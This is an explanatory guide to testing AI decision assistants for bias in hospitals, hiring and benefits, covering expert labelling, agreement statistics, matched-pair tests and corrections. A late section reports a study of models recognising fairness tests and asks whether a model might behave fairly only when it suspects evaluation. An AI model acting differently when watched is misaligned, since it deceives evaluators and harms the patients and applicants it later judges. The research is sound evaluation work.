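Wilson and colleagues found that taking an implicit association test before reviewing résumés made participants 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests including such tests in training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and ensuring that reviewers whose speed is measured aren't penalized for overriding it. Both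 suggestions are sensible, but a general course is not enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had completed one and still followed bad advice.

All of these tests need a right answer to compare decisions with. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether advice has biased a reviewer without knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. Unlike an exam question, a borderline referral or a fair shortlist has no answer key.

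## How domain experts set the standard for a good decision

When a decision has no answer key, experts in the field have to write one. A model can have a high average score on a general benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models, and still perform poorly on the one decision an organisation cares about. Choosing the model with the best score therefore doesn't replace the experts' work.

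### Why general benchmarks are not enough

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) measured the fairness of eight models on 12 datasets covering nine uses, including medicine, law, recruitment and education. It scored each model from 0 (least fair) to 1 (fairest) on each dataset. Low bias in one area did not predict low bias in another. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on film recommendations but 0.10 on a set of social media posts about mental health. It scored 0.65 on a second mental health dataset, so even two tests from the same field can give very different results.

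Each model also has an overall score, which gives the most weight to areas where bias could do severe harm. Claude 4 came first and o4-mini second. On the two medical datasets alone, however, o4-mini averaged 0.76 and Claude 4 averaged 0.71, so a hospital that chose by overall score would have picked the less fair of the two for medical use.

A high fairness score can also be worthless, because a model that gets most cases wrong for everyone can still score well. Llama 3.1 8B tied for first place for fairness on legal judgment, but the Llama models were very inaccurate on that task.

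Medical benchmarks are closer to a hospital's needs, but they have a similar weakness. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions on topics such as fairness, privacy and resistance to manipulation. The 16 models tested did consistently better on ordinary medical knowledge than on MedGuard.

One part of MedGuard asked models to predict the risk of death or the cost of care for patients who differed only in sex, race or ethnicity. It counted a model as fair only if the prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11. The rule is questionable for sex, because a difference is sometimes medically justified. Specialists can judge whether it is justified for each illness, instead of applying one rule to every illness as a general benchmark does.

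### Defining the decision and the facts that count

Experts start by writing down the exact decision the model will make. Physicians might write, "Using one family doctor's letter about an adult with stomach pain, recommend a specialist appointment or no referral," rather than "Help with referrals," which is too vague to test. The longer wording specifies what information the model gets, which actions it can recommend and which patients it should not handle.

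The physicians should also list everyone the decision affects. A needless referral may delay another patient's appointment. Benchmarks can leave such people out. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They told the physicians who set the standard to consider only medical harm to the patient, not financial harm or harm to the health system. That is reasonable for comparing medical advice, but a hospital with a long waiting list would need a broader definition of harm.

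Next, the physicians decide which facts should influence the recommendation, such as symptoms and test results, and which shouldn't, such as a preference for morning appointments. For age, sex and ethnicity, they need to make a separate decision for each illness and write down the reason.

Wu and colleagues found irrelevant details efficiently by having a language model propose 20 changes to each case, such as an addition to the patient's medical history. Specialists then picked ten that would make the case look different without changing the right advice. This produced 1,000 variants, and every model did worse on them than on the original cases.

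### Choosing a reference standard

Outcomes are the best reference standard when the hospital has them, but it seldom learns what happened to every patient it sent home. Guidelines can cover some of the cases where the outcome is unknown. But *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) points out that guidelines leave many cases to clinical judgement, and that many poorer countries lack a comprehensive set. For the remaining cases, the hospital needs a panel of experts. It can use all three standards in one test, as long as it records which one applies to each case.

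A panel can rate a range of possible actions instead of naming a single right answer. Wu and colleagues listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take across the 100 cases in NOHARM, such as ordering a particular blood test. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should recommend the action, 3 or less means a doctor shouldn't, and anything in between is uncertain. The further a rating is from 5, the more harm a mistake could do, so leaving out an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 could cause severe harm. The physicians could also mark actions as equally good alternatives, such as two suitable antibiotics.

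This standard covers what a model leaves out as well as what it recommends. Across 24 AI systems, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a reviewer who only looked for mistakes in the models' text could easily have missed most of them.

Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. The rates assume that a doctor follows the advice as if it were complete. The program that graded the advice often counted an action as missing if the text implied it without stating it.

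When a model writes free text, experts also have to agree on which qualities make the text good. Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, did this for intensive care. They recruited 58 panelists from 12 countries and regions, and 42 of them voted on whether each of 24 criteria was necessary. The researchers summarised each vote with the content validity ratio:

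Ratio = (votes for "necessary" − half of all votes) / half of all votes

The ratio is 1 if everyone considers a criterion necessary and 0 if exactly half do. To pass, a criterion needed 30 of the 42 votes, a ratio of (30 − 21) / 21 ≈ 0.43. Twenty-one criteria passed. Everyone voted for accuracy of content, while planning of next steps fell one vote short.

IMPACT gives hospitals a useful checklist for assessing a model's advice, but someone still has to know what accurate advice would be in each case. The panel was also less varied than you might expect from the number of countries, because 25 of the 42 voters were from Taiwan. No patients took part, and patient-centred care was among the criteria that passed with the least support. Yeh and colleagues have not yet tested whether advice that scores well leads to better outcomes.

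### Asking experts what each error costs

To set how bad each error is relative to the other, the hospital can ask each physician, "How many healthy patients would you be willing to refer to avoid sending home one who is ill?" If the answer is r, a missed illness is r times as bad as a false alarm, and the hospital's referral rule simplifies to a threshold of 1 / (1 + r). An answer of 9 gives the hospital's 10% threshold. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same formula to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence. Its main results treat wrongly taking a kidney out of the sequence as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, so r is 0.5 and a kidney stays only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two thirds. The researchers also chose six other values of r in advance, from 0.1 to 9, so readers with different priorities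 can see how the results change.

People can misunderstand the question. A physician who says "ten" may mean ten false alarms, or ten referrals of which one finds an illness and nine are false alarms. It helps to also ask, "What is the lowest chance of illness at which you would refer?" Someone who accepts nine false alarms should say about 10%. An answer of 30% implies only 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 false alarms, so the physician needs to reconsider one of the answers. The question should also describe the errors concretely, since a missed illness might mean a month of extra pain or an avoidable death.

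Suppose five physicians answer 5, 6, 9, 9 and 20, which gives thresholds of about 17%, 14%, 10%, 10% and 5%. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, any ratio between 4 and 49 led to the same referrals, so the hospital wouldn't need to settle this disagreement. If some patients had a 12% chance, two physicians would send them home and three would refer them. The hospital would have to choose a ratio, and it should record who chose it and why.

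A mistake should carry the same penalty no matter who makes it. *When is using AI the rational choice?* gives an example in which a missed illness counts as −10 and a correctly detected one as 2, whether or not the clinician used AI. A hospital that scores its current referrals the same way can find out whether the model would be an improvement.

Researchers often set such weights without asking the people who would use them. HALF's weights for mild, moderate and severe harm are 1, 2 and 3. Mekky and colleagues describe these as value judgements and encourage users to change them. Wu and colleagues chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of models stayed stable when they varied the weights around those values. Stability is useful in a public ranking, but it doesn't show that physicians consider one severe harm as bad as three moderate ones. A hospital shouldn't adopt either set of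 weights as its own priorities.

### Collecting and labelling cases

Test cases should come from the setting where the hospital will use the model. For NOHARM, physicians searched 4,356 written consultations at Stanford Health Care for suitable cases and changed details to protect the patients. In Rwanda, for research by Williams and colleagues, community health workers wrote questions in Kinyarwanda, the local language, about situations they might face.

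A random sample of local cases shows the kinds of cases the model will usually receive, but it can miss rare emergencies. If one letter in 200 describes an emergency, a random sample of 300 letters has a 22% chance of containing none (0.995³⁰⁰). Physicians should therefore add rare and difficult cases, but keep them separate from the random sample. Otherwise the test will misstate how often the model errs in normal use.

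Wu and colleagues kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and the recommended advice, and they added missing details where necessary. This makes the benchmark clear, but a hospital also receives letters that omit important facts or that its specialists disagree about, and a model that does well only on clear cases isn't ready for those.

Each expert should then label the cases alone, before seeing the model's output or a colleague's label. Otherwise, automation bias could lead experts to copy the model's mistakes into the labels, and the model would get credit for them. The physicians who rated actions for NOHARM could not see one another's ratings. However, eight language models had proposed the actions they rated, so the standard could be missing an action that none of those models proposed. A hospital can reduce this risk by asking physicians to write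 down their own recommendation before they see any list.

Expert labels are expensive, so an organisation may want to use a language model instead. Williams and colleagues compared the two. Six clinicians from a district hospital in Rwanda rated answers to the health workers' questions on 11 criteria, and five models then rated the same answers. Some of the answers came from language models and some from other local clinicians. The clinicians' ratings cost about $9.17 per answer, at least 75 times as much as any model's.

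The cheaper ratings were not an adequate substitute for the clinicians' ratings. The best model judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the clinicians on only four of the 11 criteria. All five models failed on potential for demographic bias, giving nearly every answer a perfect score, whereas the clinicians saw potential for bias in some. The models' instructions included no Rwandan guidelines or other local background, so better instructions might help, and newer models might do better. But an organisation that relies on a model to label its test cases could miss the bias it is looking for.

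The clinicians tended to favour answers written by other clinicians, and this bias was stronger than any model's preference for answers from its own model family. Experts who rate finished answers should therefore not know who or what wrote them.

### Measuring agreement and settling disputes

Once the experts have labelled the cases, the hospital can check how far they agree. Suppose two physicians label the same 100 letters:

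| | Physician B refers | Physician B does not refer |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician A refers** | 10 | 5 |
| **Physician A does not refer** | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 letters, but much of this agreement could be luck, because both of them rarely refer anyone. Each refers 15% of patients. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both refer a patient 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and both send a patient home 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), so they would agree on 74.5% of letters by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

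κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each physician referred half the patients and they agreed on 90 of 100 letters, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. If one physician referred 10% of patients and the other referred nobody, they would also agree on 90 letters, but kappa would be 0.

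*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of questions from surgical patients, reports that a model's ratings matched those of physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. This agreement is well above the roughly 53% expected by chance. The ratings used a few clearly defined categories, which may be why the model did much better than the judges in Rwanda.

An agreement figure also depends on what counts as agreement. Wu and colleagues report that their physicians agreed on 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they counted ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement even though these stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The researchers partly made up for this by classing a harm as severe only when all three physicians did. Excluding cases that divided the specialists probably also raised the figure. In Rwanda, the average kappa between clinicians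 was only 0.32, even though they had met to discuss every pair of ratings that differed by more than one point on a five-point scale.

How to settle a dispute depends on its cause. If one physician overlooked a line in the letter, a correction is enough. If two physicians understood the instructions differently, the hospital should rewrite the instructions and have both relabel the affected cases. If they understand everything and still disagree, the hospital can accept either answer or require the model to pass such cases to a person.

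A validation team should keep the labels that experts gave before discussing them. In the Rwandan study, a supervising clinician led the discussions, but the researchers didn't record how the ratings changed, so readers can't tell how much the clinicians agreed beforehand. A junior doctor who changed a rating might have been persuaded by a good argument or might have given way to the supervisor. The researchers also removed 18 answers on which the clinicians couldn't agree, and these may have been the most informative ones.

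### When experts disagree or share a bias

The main objection to relying on experts is that they may be a poor standard. They disagree with one another and have biases, and a careful procedure may only make those biases look official. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Poland, where boards of experts decide whether disabled people qualify for support.

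Eighteen physicians and 17 psychologists assessed ten fictional people with conditions such as autism, ADHD or dyslexia. They rated how well each person functioned and decided whether that person needed constant or long-term care. The two professions gave similar ratings of functioning, but physicians decided that an average of 3.67 of the ten people needed care, compared with 5.35 for psychologists. If the professions did not really differ, a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

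Under the Polish rules, the decision depends on whether people can meet their "basic life needs" without help. In interviews, most physicians took this to mean physical needs and self-care, such as eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists also included emotional, social and communication needs. This difference may explain why the two groups made different decisions. Seven language models made decisions similar to the physicians' and mostly defined the term as the physicians did.

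A matched-pair test would not have exposed this problem. The researchers changed the order of the information in some cases and the person's photograph in others, and found no significant effect on either the experts or the models, although the samples were small. The decisions still depended on a definition that nobody had agreed on, so a model might pass when tested against a panel of physicians but fail against a panel of psychologists.

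Outcome data can correct some expert errors. If patients the panel would have sent home often turn out to be ill, the panel's judgement was wrong. Outcomes also matter because a model that disagrees with experts may be right. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, an earlier analysis of the Rwandan questions, reports that models' answers scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians' answers on a five-point scale. But outcomes can't show whether communication is a basic need, because that isn't a question about what will happen.

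A more varied panel reveals such differences. *Artificial Authority* recommends using several human raters so that one perspective doesn't become the "ground truth". But variety can't remove a bias that every member shares, and a majority vote may only reflect who was invited. For example, a panel of two physicians and one psychologist would usually adopt the physicians' definition.

The people affected can notice things that professionals miss. The researchers in the Polish study are all neurodivergent, and they argue that this experience can reveal assumptions that others overlook. Patients can also describe how bad an error is to live with, which should inform the cost ratio. But they can't settle medical facts, and they may disagree with one another or with people waiting for the same appointments.

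Finally, the hospital can report disagreement between experts instead of averaging it out. For the Polish decision, it would publish the model's agreement with physicians and with psychologists separately, along with the definition each group used. The figures wouldn't show which definition is right. Whoever has the authority to write the rules has to choose, and until they do, no test can establish that the model decides these cases correctly.

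## How to test the model on local cases

Once a hospital has labelled cases and an agreed cost ratio, it can run five tests on its assistant. A bank could run the same tests with loan applications, and an employer with résumés. Whoever runs the tests should write down what counts as failure before starting, because a poor result is easy to excuse afterwards.

### Test the system that will be used

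The hospital should test the exact version of the model it plans to use, with the same prompt, settings, documents and tools, because the setup can affect the model's answers more than the patient's identity does. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on the same invented pain cases. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex was statistically significant after correction. But the share of responses that gave a White man the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

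A model's behaviour can change even if its name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in start-ups, then sent identical prompts to the same dated version a year later. The model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk to about four-fifths of what it was. Facchini couldn't determine the cause. The three other models from the first round were no longer available in the same way, and the notice providers promised for such changes ranged from none to six months. The hospital should therefore save the date and the reported model version with every response.

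If several models work together, the hospital should test them as a team. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of models triaged 120 real emergency cases. Adding the word "Black" to the patient's description made the team's decision more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and made no difference in the other three. According to the article, a team can behave this way even if each model passes the usual checks on accuracy and group averages.

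### Test 1: repeat runs

The hospital takes a sample of letters and runs each one ten times, in separate conversations, without changing anything. For each letter, it calculates how often two runs disagree. If the assistant recommends referral in k of R runs:

Disagreement = k × (R − k) / (R × (R − 1) / 2)

With eight referrals in ten runs, 16 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, or 36%. The average of this percentage over all letters is the assistant's noise rate.

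In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical assistant ten times on each of 16 invented cases and recorded six decisions per run. Decisions differed between identical runs 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. A high rate can therefore mean that the instructions are vague. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither model size nor developer explained the differences, so a hospital can't rely on a rate measured on another system.

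The assistant fails if its recommendation varies on letters that the physicians consider clear, or if it varies on more borderline letters than the hospital will accept. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the noise in the main model that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested. Setting the randomness to zero eliminated disagreement in three of four models on the researchers' own computer, but not in a model they accessed over the internet. Either remedy changes the system, so a hospital that adopts one should run the remaining tests with it in place.

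### Test 2: reordered and reworded letters

Next, the hospital prepares versions of each letter that present the same facts in a different order or in different words. A physician checks that the meaning hasn't changed. If the prompt lists the possible answers, some versions should list them in reverse order. The hospital then compares the referral rates and counts how often the decision changes. The assistant fails if the referral rate moves by more than the physicians' limit, or if decisions change clearly more often than they do between identical runs.

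The order in which candidates are listed can affect a model's ranking as much as their identity does. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models rank sets of four candidates for jobs, loans or emergency care. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest effect of identity in the same rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

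Rewording also provides a control for the next test. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender and to 14.1% when they only reworded a sentence. Anyone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

For a fair comparison, the rewording should alter about as much text as the change of identity does. A small Llama model changed 6% of its decisions about whether patients could look after themselves at home when Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the text, and 14% when they reworded 60%. Repeat runs alone are not a sufficient control. In another of their experiments, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the noise between identical runs, but 12 of those 14 were not clearly larger than the effect of rewording. Some rewordings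 may have subtly changed the medical meaning, which would make this comparison too strict.

### Test 3: matched pairs on identity

Now the hospital prepares two versions of 400 letters that differ only in the patient's sex. It runs each version once, mixing them in random order. Suppose the results are:

| | Woman referred | Woman not referred |
|---|---|---|
| **Man referred** | 48 | 22 |
| **Man not referred** | 8 | 322 |

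The decision changes in 30 pairs. In 22 of them only the man gets a referral, and in 8 only the woman does. The net gap is (22 − 8) / 400, or 3.5 percentage points against women.

If sex had no effect, each of the 30 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 22 or more heads in 30 tosses is about 0.8%. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven result against men, gives p ≈ 0.016. This exact sign test is the version of McNemar's test to use when few decisions change.

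The hospital also needs to know how large the gap might be:

Standard error = √(22 + 8 − (22 − 8)² / 400) / 400 ≈ 1.4 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 0.8 to 6.2 points.

The 30 changes are 7.5% of the pairs, less than the 8.7% that Bellibatlu and colleagues found between identical runs. Noise alone could produce that many changes, so it would be wrong to report that sex changed the decision for 7.5% of patients. The evidence of bias is that most of the changes go in one direction.

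This is why the hospital needs to run identical letters more than once as a control. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) compares models that assess the work of call-centre staff. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.57% and 10.88% of their judgements when the test altered identity details. But Claude never changed its judgement between identical runs, while DeepSeek did so 9% of the time, so most of DeepSeek's changes could be noise.

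A change rate no higher than the noise rate doesn't prove that the assistant is fair, though. Suppose a borderline letter leads to referral in 50% of runs for a man and 40% for a woman. Two runs of the man's letter disagree 50% of the time, but so do one run of his letter and one of the woman's (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4). Counting the changes by direction reveals the bias, because the man alone gets a referral in 30% of pairs and the woman alone in 20%.

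Identical runs can also expose a fault in the test. If the hospital runs the men's letters a second time, the disagreements should split about evenly between the two runs. An uneven split suggests that something changed between them, such as the model. In a pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, two results looked like bias, but the researchers had to discard both because they had reworded one prompt for the comparison patient only.

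A model shouldn't automatically pass just because the test finds no statistically significant difference. With about 30 changes in 400 pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 3.8 points but will usually miss a gap of 2 points. Young and Matthews's first study, for example, couldn't rule out differences of about 20 points in opioid recommendations.

They also used a better rule, which is to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and pass the model only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. If the hospital's limit is 3 points in either direction, an even split of 15 and 15 passes, with an interval from −2.3 to +2.3, but a split of 22 and 8 fails, with an interval from 1.3 to 5.7.

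The limit applies where the physicians have decided that sex shouldn't matter. Wong (2026) shows in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* why they need to decide this for each illness. Wong gave three models a description of a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent young men to the emergency room in 96.7% of runs and young women in 6.7%. For the women, the models favoured a diagnosis that is more common in women of childbearing age. Wong argues that this shouldn't make their care less urgent, because the same symptoms can have a more dangerous cause. The study ran each version 30 times, so it measured the gap for this case precisely, but it used only one set of symptoms and can't show how common such gaps are.

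### Test 4: errors and calibration in each group

Even an assistant that ignores the word "female" may miss more illnesses in women if their symptoms differ from the ones it has learned to recognize. Matched pairs can't reveal this, because both versions describe the same symptoms. For the fourth test, the hospital therefore runs the original letters through the assistant and compares its recommendations with the experts' labels or the patients' outcomes. For each group, the hospital calculates the share of ill patients the assistant failed to refer and the share of healthy patients it referred needlessly.

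Estimating these rates reliably takes many cases. If the assistant misses 12 of 40 ill women and 6 of 40 ill men, the rates are 30% and 15%, but a difference this large could easily be due to chance. If 5% of patients are ill, finding 40 ill women takes roughly 800 letters about women. The hospital can collect enough cases sooner by adding letters about patients it already knows were ill, provided they resemble the patients it will see.

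The hospital should also ask the assistant for each patient's probability of illness and check its calibration: of the patients given a 10% chance, about 10% should turn out to be ill. Suppose the assistant gives this figure to 100 women and 100 men, and 18 of the women and 9 of the men are ill. If the women's true average risk were 10%, 18 or more cases would occur only about 1% of the time. The assistant is therefore probably underestimating women's risk, so with a 10% referral threshold, women would need a higher true risk than men to be referred. This check must use only the random sample of letters, because adding extra ill patients would make even accurate probabilities look too low.

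The assistant fails if it misses illness in any group more often than the physicians' limit allows, or if its probabilities are far enough off to put patients on the wrong side of the threshold. If a group has too few cases to judge, the assistant hasn't passed for that group, and the hospital should collect more letters from the group or report the result as unknown.

### Test 5: implied costs

For the last test, the hospital asks for a probability and a recommendation in separate conversations, estimates the cost ratio that best fits the assistant's choices, and compares it with the ratio of 9 that the physicians set. It should also estimate a range for the fitted ratio by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the letters, as Yamin and colleagues did. If the fitted costs explain few of the decisions, the assistant also fails the test, because its choices show no clear priority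 to compare with the physicians'.

A different ratio matters only if it changes decisions, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. The hospital can therefore define failure as an increase in total cost above a limit it sets in advance. Calculating the ratio separately for men and women would show whether the assistant tolerates more missed illnesses in one group.

### What no errors in 300 cases means

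Suppose the assistant makes no serious error on 300 randomly chosen letters. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. A convenient approximation is:

Upper limit ≈ 3 / number of cases without an error

At 20,000 letters a year, a 1% error rate would mean 200 serious errors. Lowering the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 letters without an error. For a group with only 60 letters in the sample, the limit is about 5% even if none of them contains an error.

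Running the same 300 letters ten times still gives only 300 cases, because repeated runs add no information about other patients. Young and Matthews faced this limit with their six home-made cases. Even if all six had shifted in the same direction, the p-value could not have been lower than 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.03, however many times the models answered, so they relied mainly on a second set of 50 cases.

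### Many comparisons

If the hospital tests four groups on five illnesses, it makes 20 comparisons. Even with no real bias, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one has a p-value below 0.05, assuming the comparisons are independent. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.0025. The matched-pair result, with a p-value of 0.016, would then not be significant.

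It is better to choose the few most important comparisons before testing, treat results from the others as tentative, and check any promising ones on new letters.

Comparing only the highest and lowest of several groups causes a similar problem. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show that when six groups differ only by noise, the average gap between the highest and lowest is still about 2.25 times the average gap between two runs. In an earlier draft, they had interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. The right control is the range across six identical runs.

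### Names and other signals of identity

Morla and colleagues found that the perceived social class of the names in their test varied with the intended race, so a difference in results between names could reflect either one. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, warn that names may also signal education, income and citizenship, and recommend names for which researchers have measured these impressions. Testers should also use several names per group, because a model may react to one unusual name.

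Different signals of the same identity can produce opposite results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race through names, dialect, past conversations or an explicit label. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested that Black users got more favourable answers than White users, and others suggested the reverse. A hospital should therefore test the signals that appear in its own letters, such as names and titles, and report the results for each one separately. If it finds a gap between names, it can change only the patient's occupation or address to see whether class might explain the gap.

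### Invented cases and real records

An invented case may leave out whatever triggers a bias, or include something that hides it. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patients' own numerical pain ratings in the cases. The models' answers followed those ratings, so the researchers removed them before testing for bias.

The evidence is mixed on whether invented cases give the same results as real ones. In pain management, the results agree. An earlier test reviewed by Young and Matthews used 40 real hospital cases with GPT-4 and Gemini and also found no effect of race or sex. In hiring, Morla and colleagues cite research in which telling models not to discriminate worked in bare scenarios but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. In triage, the UT Southwestern team used real records and found harm from details such as frequent emergency visits, which a test that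 changes only race or sex would miss. These studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of realism. A hospital's safest choice is to edit its own real letters and keep their usual abbreviations, gaps and irrelevant history.

Recent local letters also reduce the risk that the test cases were in the model's training data. Published cases can make a model look more accurate than it is, because it may have memorised the answers. This matters less for matched pairs, since both versions of a case would have appeared in training equally often. Young and Matthews used six unpublished cases and 50 that had been public since 2021, and found no bias that remained after correction in either set. After testing, the hospital should keep its letters private so that it can use them again.

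### Models that recognise a test

A model might treat patients equally only when it suspects a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under names that signalled different races, and later asked them to say in their own words what the request had been for. The models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They had ranked the four candidates equally every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties therefore don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, since they may have ranked the candidates equally because the applications were otherwise identical.

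When the researchers disguised the test by giving the candidates different qualifications, the models called it a fairness test in only 2% of their answers. The researchers still found no significant effect of race. This is reassuring for those five models, although some may have recognised the test without saying so. A hospital can lower this risk by presenting one letter per conversation, in the usual format, without mentioning a test.

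A hospital should also check that its tests can detect a real bias. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by adding artificial gaps to their triage results. Their analysis measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. The hospital could do the same by changing some of the assistant's recommendations to disadvantage women before analysing them. If the analysis misses a gap as large as the hospital's limit, the hospital needs more letters before it can pass the assistant.

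## From test results to a decision on deployment

If the assistant fails a test, the hospital can try to correct it before rejecting it. The hospital can change the prompt or the letters and, if it has access to the weights, the model's internal calculations.

### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest correction is to tell the model to avoid the bias. In the CogBias tests, Huang and colleagues compared three models' answers with and without such instructions. They report that the instructions raised "position independence" by 40.5% on opinion questions but lowered "accuracy" by 4.4% on questions that test judgement, though neither name describes its measure exactly.

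Position independence measures how close a model comes to picking the first option half the time:

Position independence = 1 − 2 × |share of answers that pick the first option − 0.5|

Without instructions, the three models picked the first option about 78% of the time, for a score of 0.44. Adding 0.405 raises the score to about 0.85, equivalent to picking the first option 58% of the time. But the prompts with instructions also listed the options in a different order. Suppose a model picks "get better" for living standards wherever that option appears. Moving the option from first place to last lowers the model's share of first-option answers, even though order doesn't affect its choice. The 40.5% therefore combines the effects of the instruction and the reshuffling.

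On the judgement questions, "accuracy" is the share of answers that match the model's own answer to the same question without a misleading detail, such as an anchor, so the 4.4% drop doesn't mean that the models got more facts wrong. The comparison answers seem to have come from prompts without the instruction. If so, an instruction that made a model more cautious about every forecast would also reduce the matches. A cleaner test would add the instruction to the prompts both with and without the misleading detail.

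The average also hides large differences between biases. The same kind of instruction increased matches by 6.6 points for framing, but reduced them by 13.4 points for the halo effect (letting one good quality influence how other qualities are judged) and by 21 points for hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing rewards that come soon).

A user can also question the model after it answers. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, asked GPT-4o to assign words to Sara or John. It gave Sara words such as "home" and "children", and John words such as "office" and "salary". When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", the model described its answer as a gender stereotype. This follow-up question can alert a user to a problem, but Hills presents only examples and doesn't measure whether final decisions improve. The question would not help a physician if the model's replies cast doubt on right answers as readily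 as on wrong ones.

### Shuffling options and removing identity details

Shuffling the options prevents a model from consistently favouring one because of its position, but it turns the bias into noise. If a letter is borderline and the assistant picks whichever option comes first, chance decides whether the patient sees a specialist. It is safer to ask twice, once in each order, and pass any disagreement to a physician. This can be a lot of work, though, because order changed a large share of the choices in the CogBias comparisons.

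Removing names and other identity details from résumés may not be enough to prevent unequal treatment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. The models favoured applicants with links to the historically Black colleges. College names can also signal prestige or region, but a correction aimed at race greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that the models were inferring race.

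In medicine, removing a detail such as the patient's sex can also remove information that the assistant needs to estimate the risk of illness.

### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks also tested four warnings against discrimination, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. They gave models real résumés with names that signalled race and gender. In a simple prompt, the warnings worked, and the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from a public careers page to the prompt.

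Adding details about Meta raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older Claude model because the newer one rejected almost everyone. All the gaps favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

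The gaps remained after the researchers removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, so those phrases alone don't explain them. The models' written reasoning didn't help to find the cause either, since it never mentioned race or gender.

### Changing the model's internals

In four models whose weights are public, Karvonen and Marks corrected the bias inside the model. They first found the direction that separates the average internal representation of one group from that of the other. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint along that direction:

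New representation = old representation − (c − m) × u

Here u is the direction, c is the applicant's position along it, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 6 and the other 2, the midpoint is 4, and every applicant's position is set to 4. The model keeps the rest of its information about the applicant but can no longer separate the groups along that direction.

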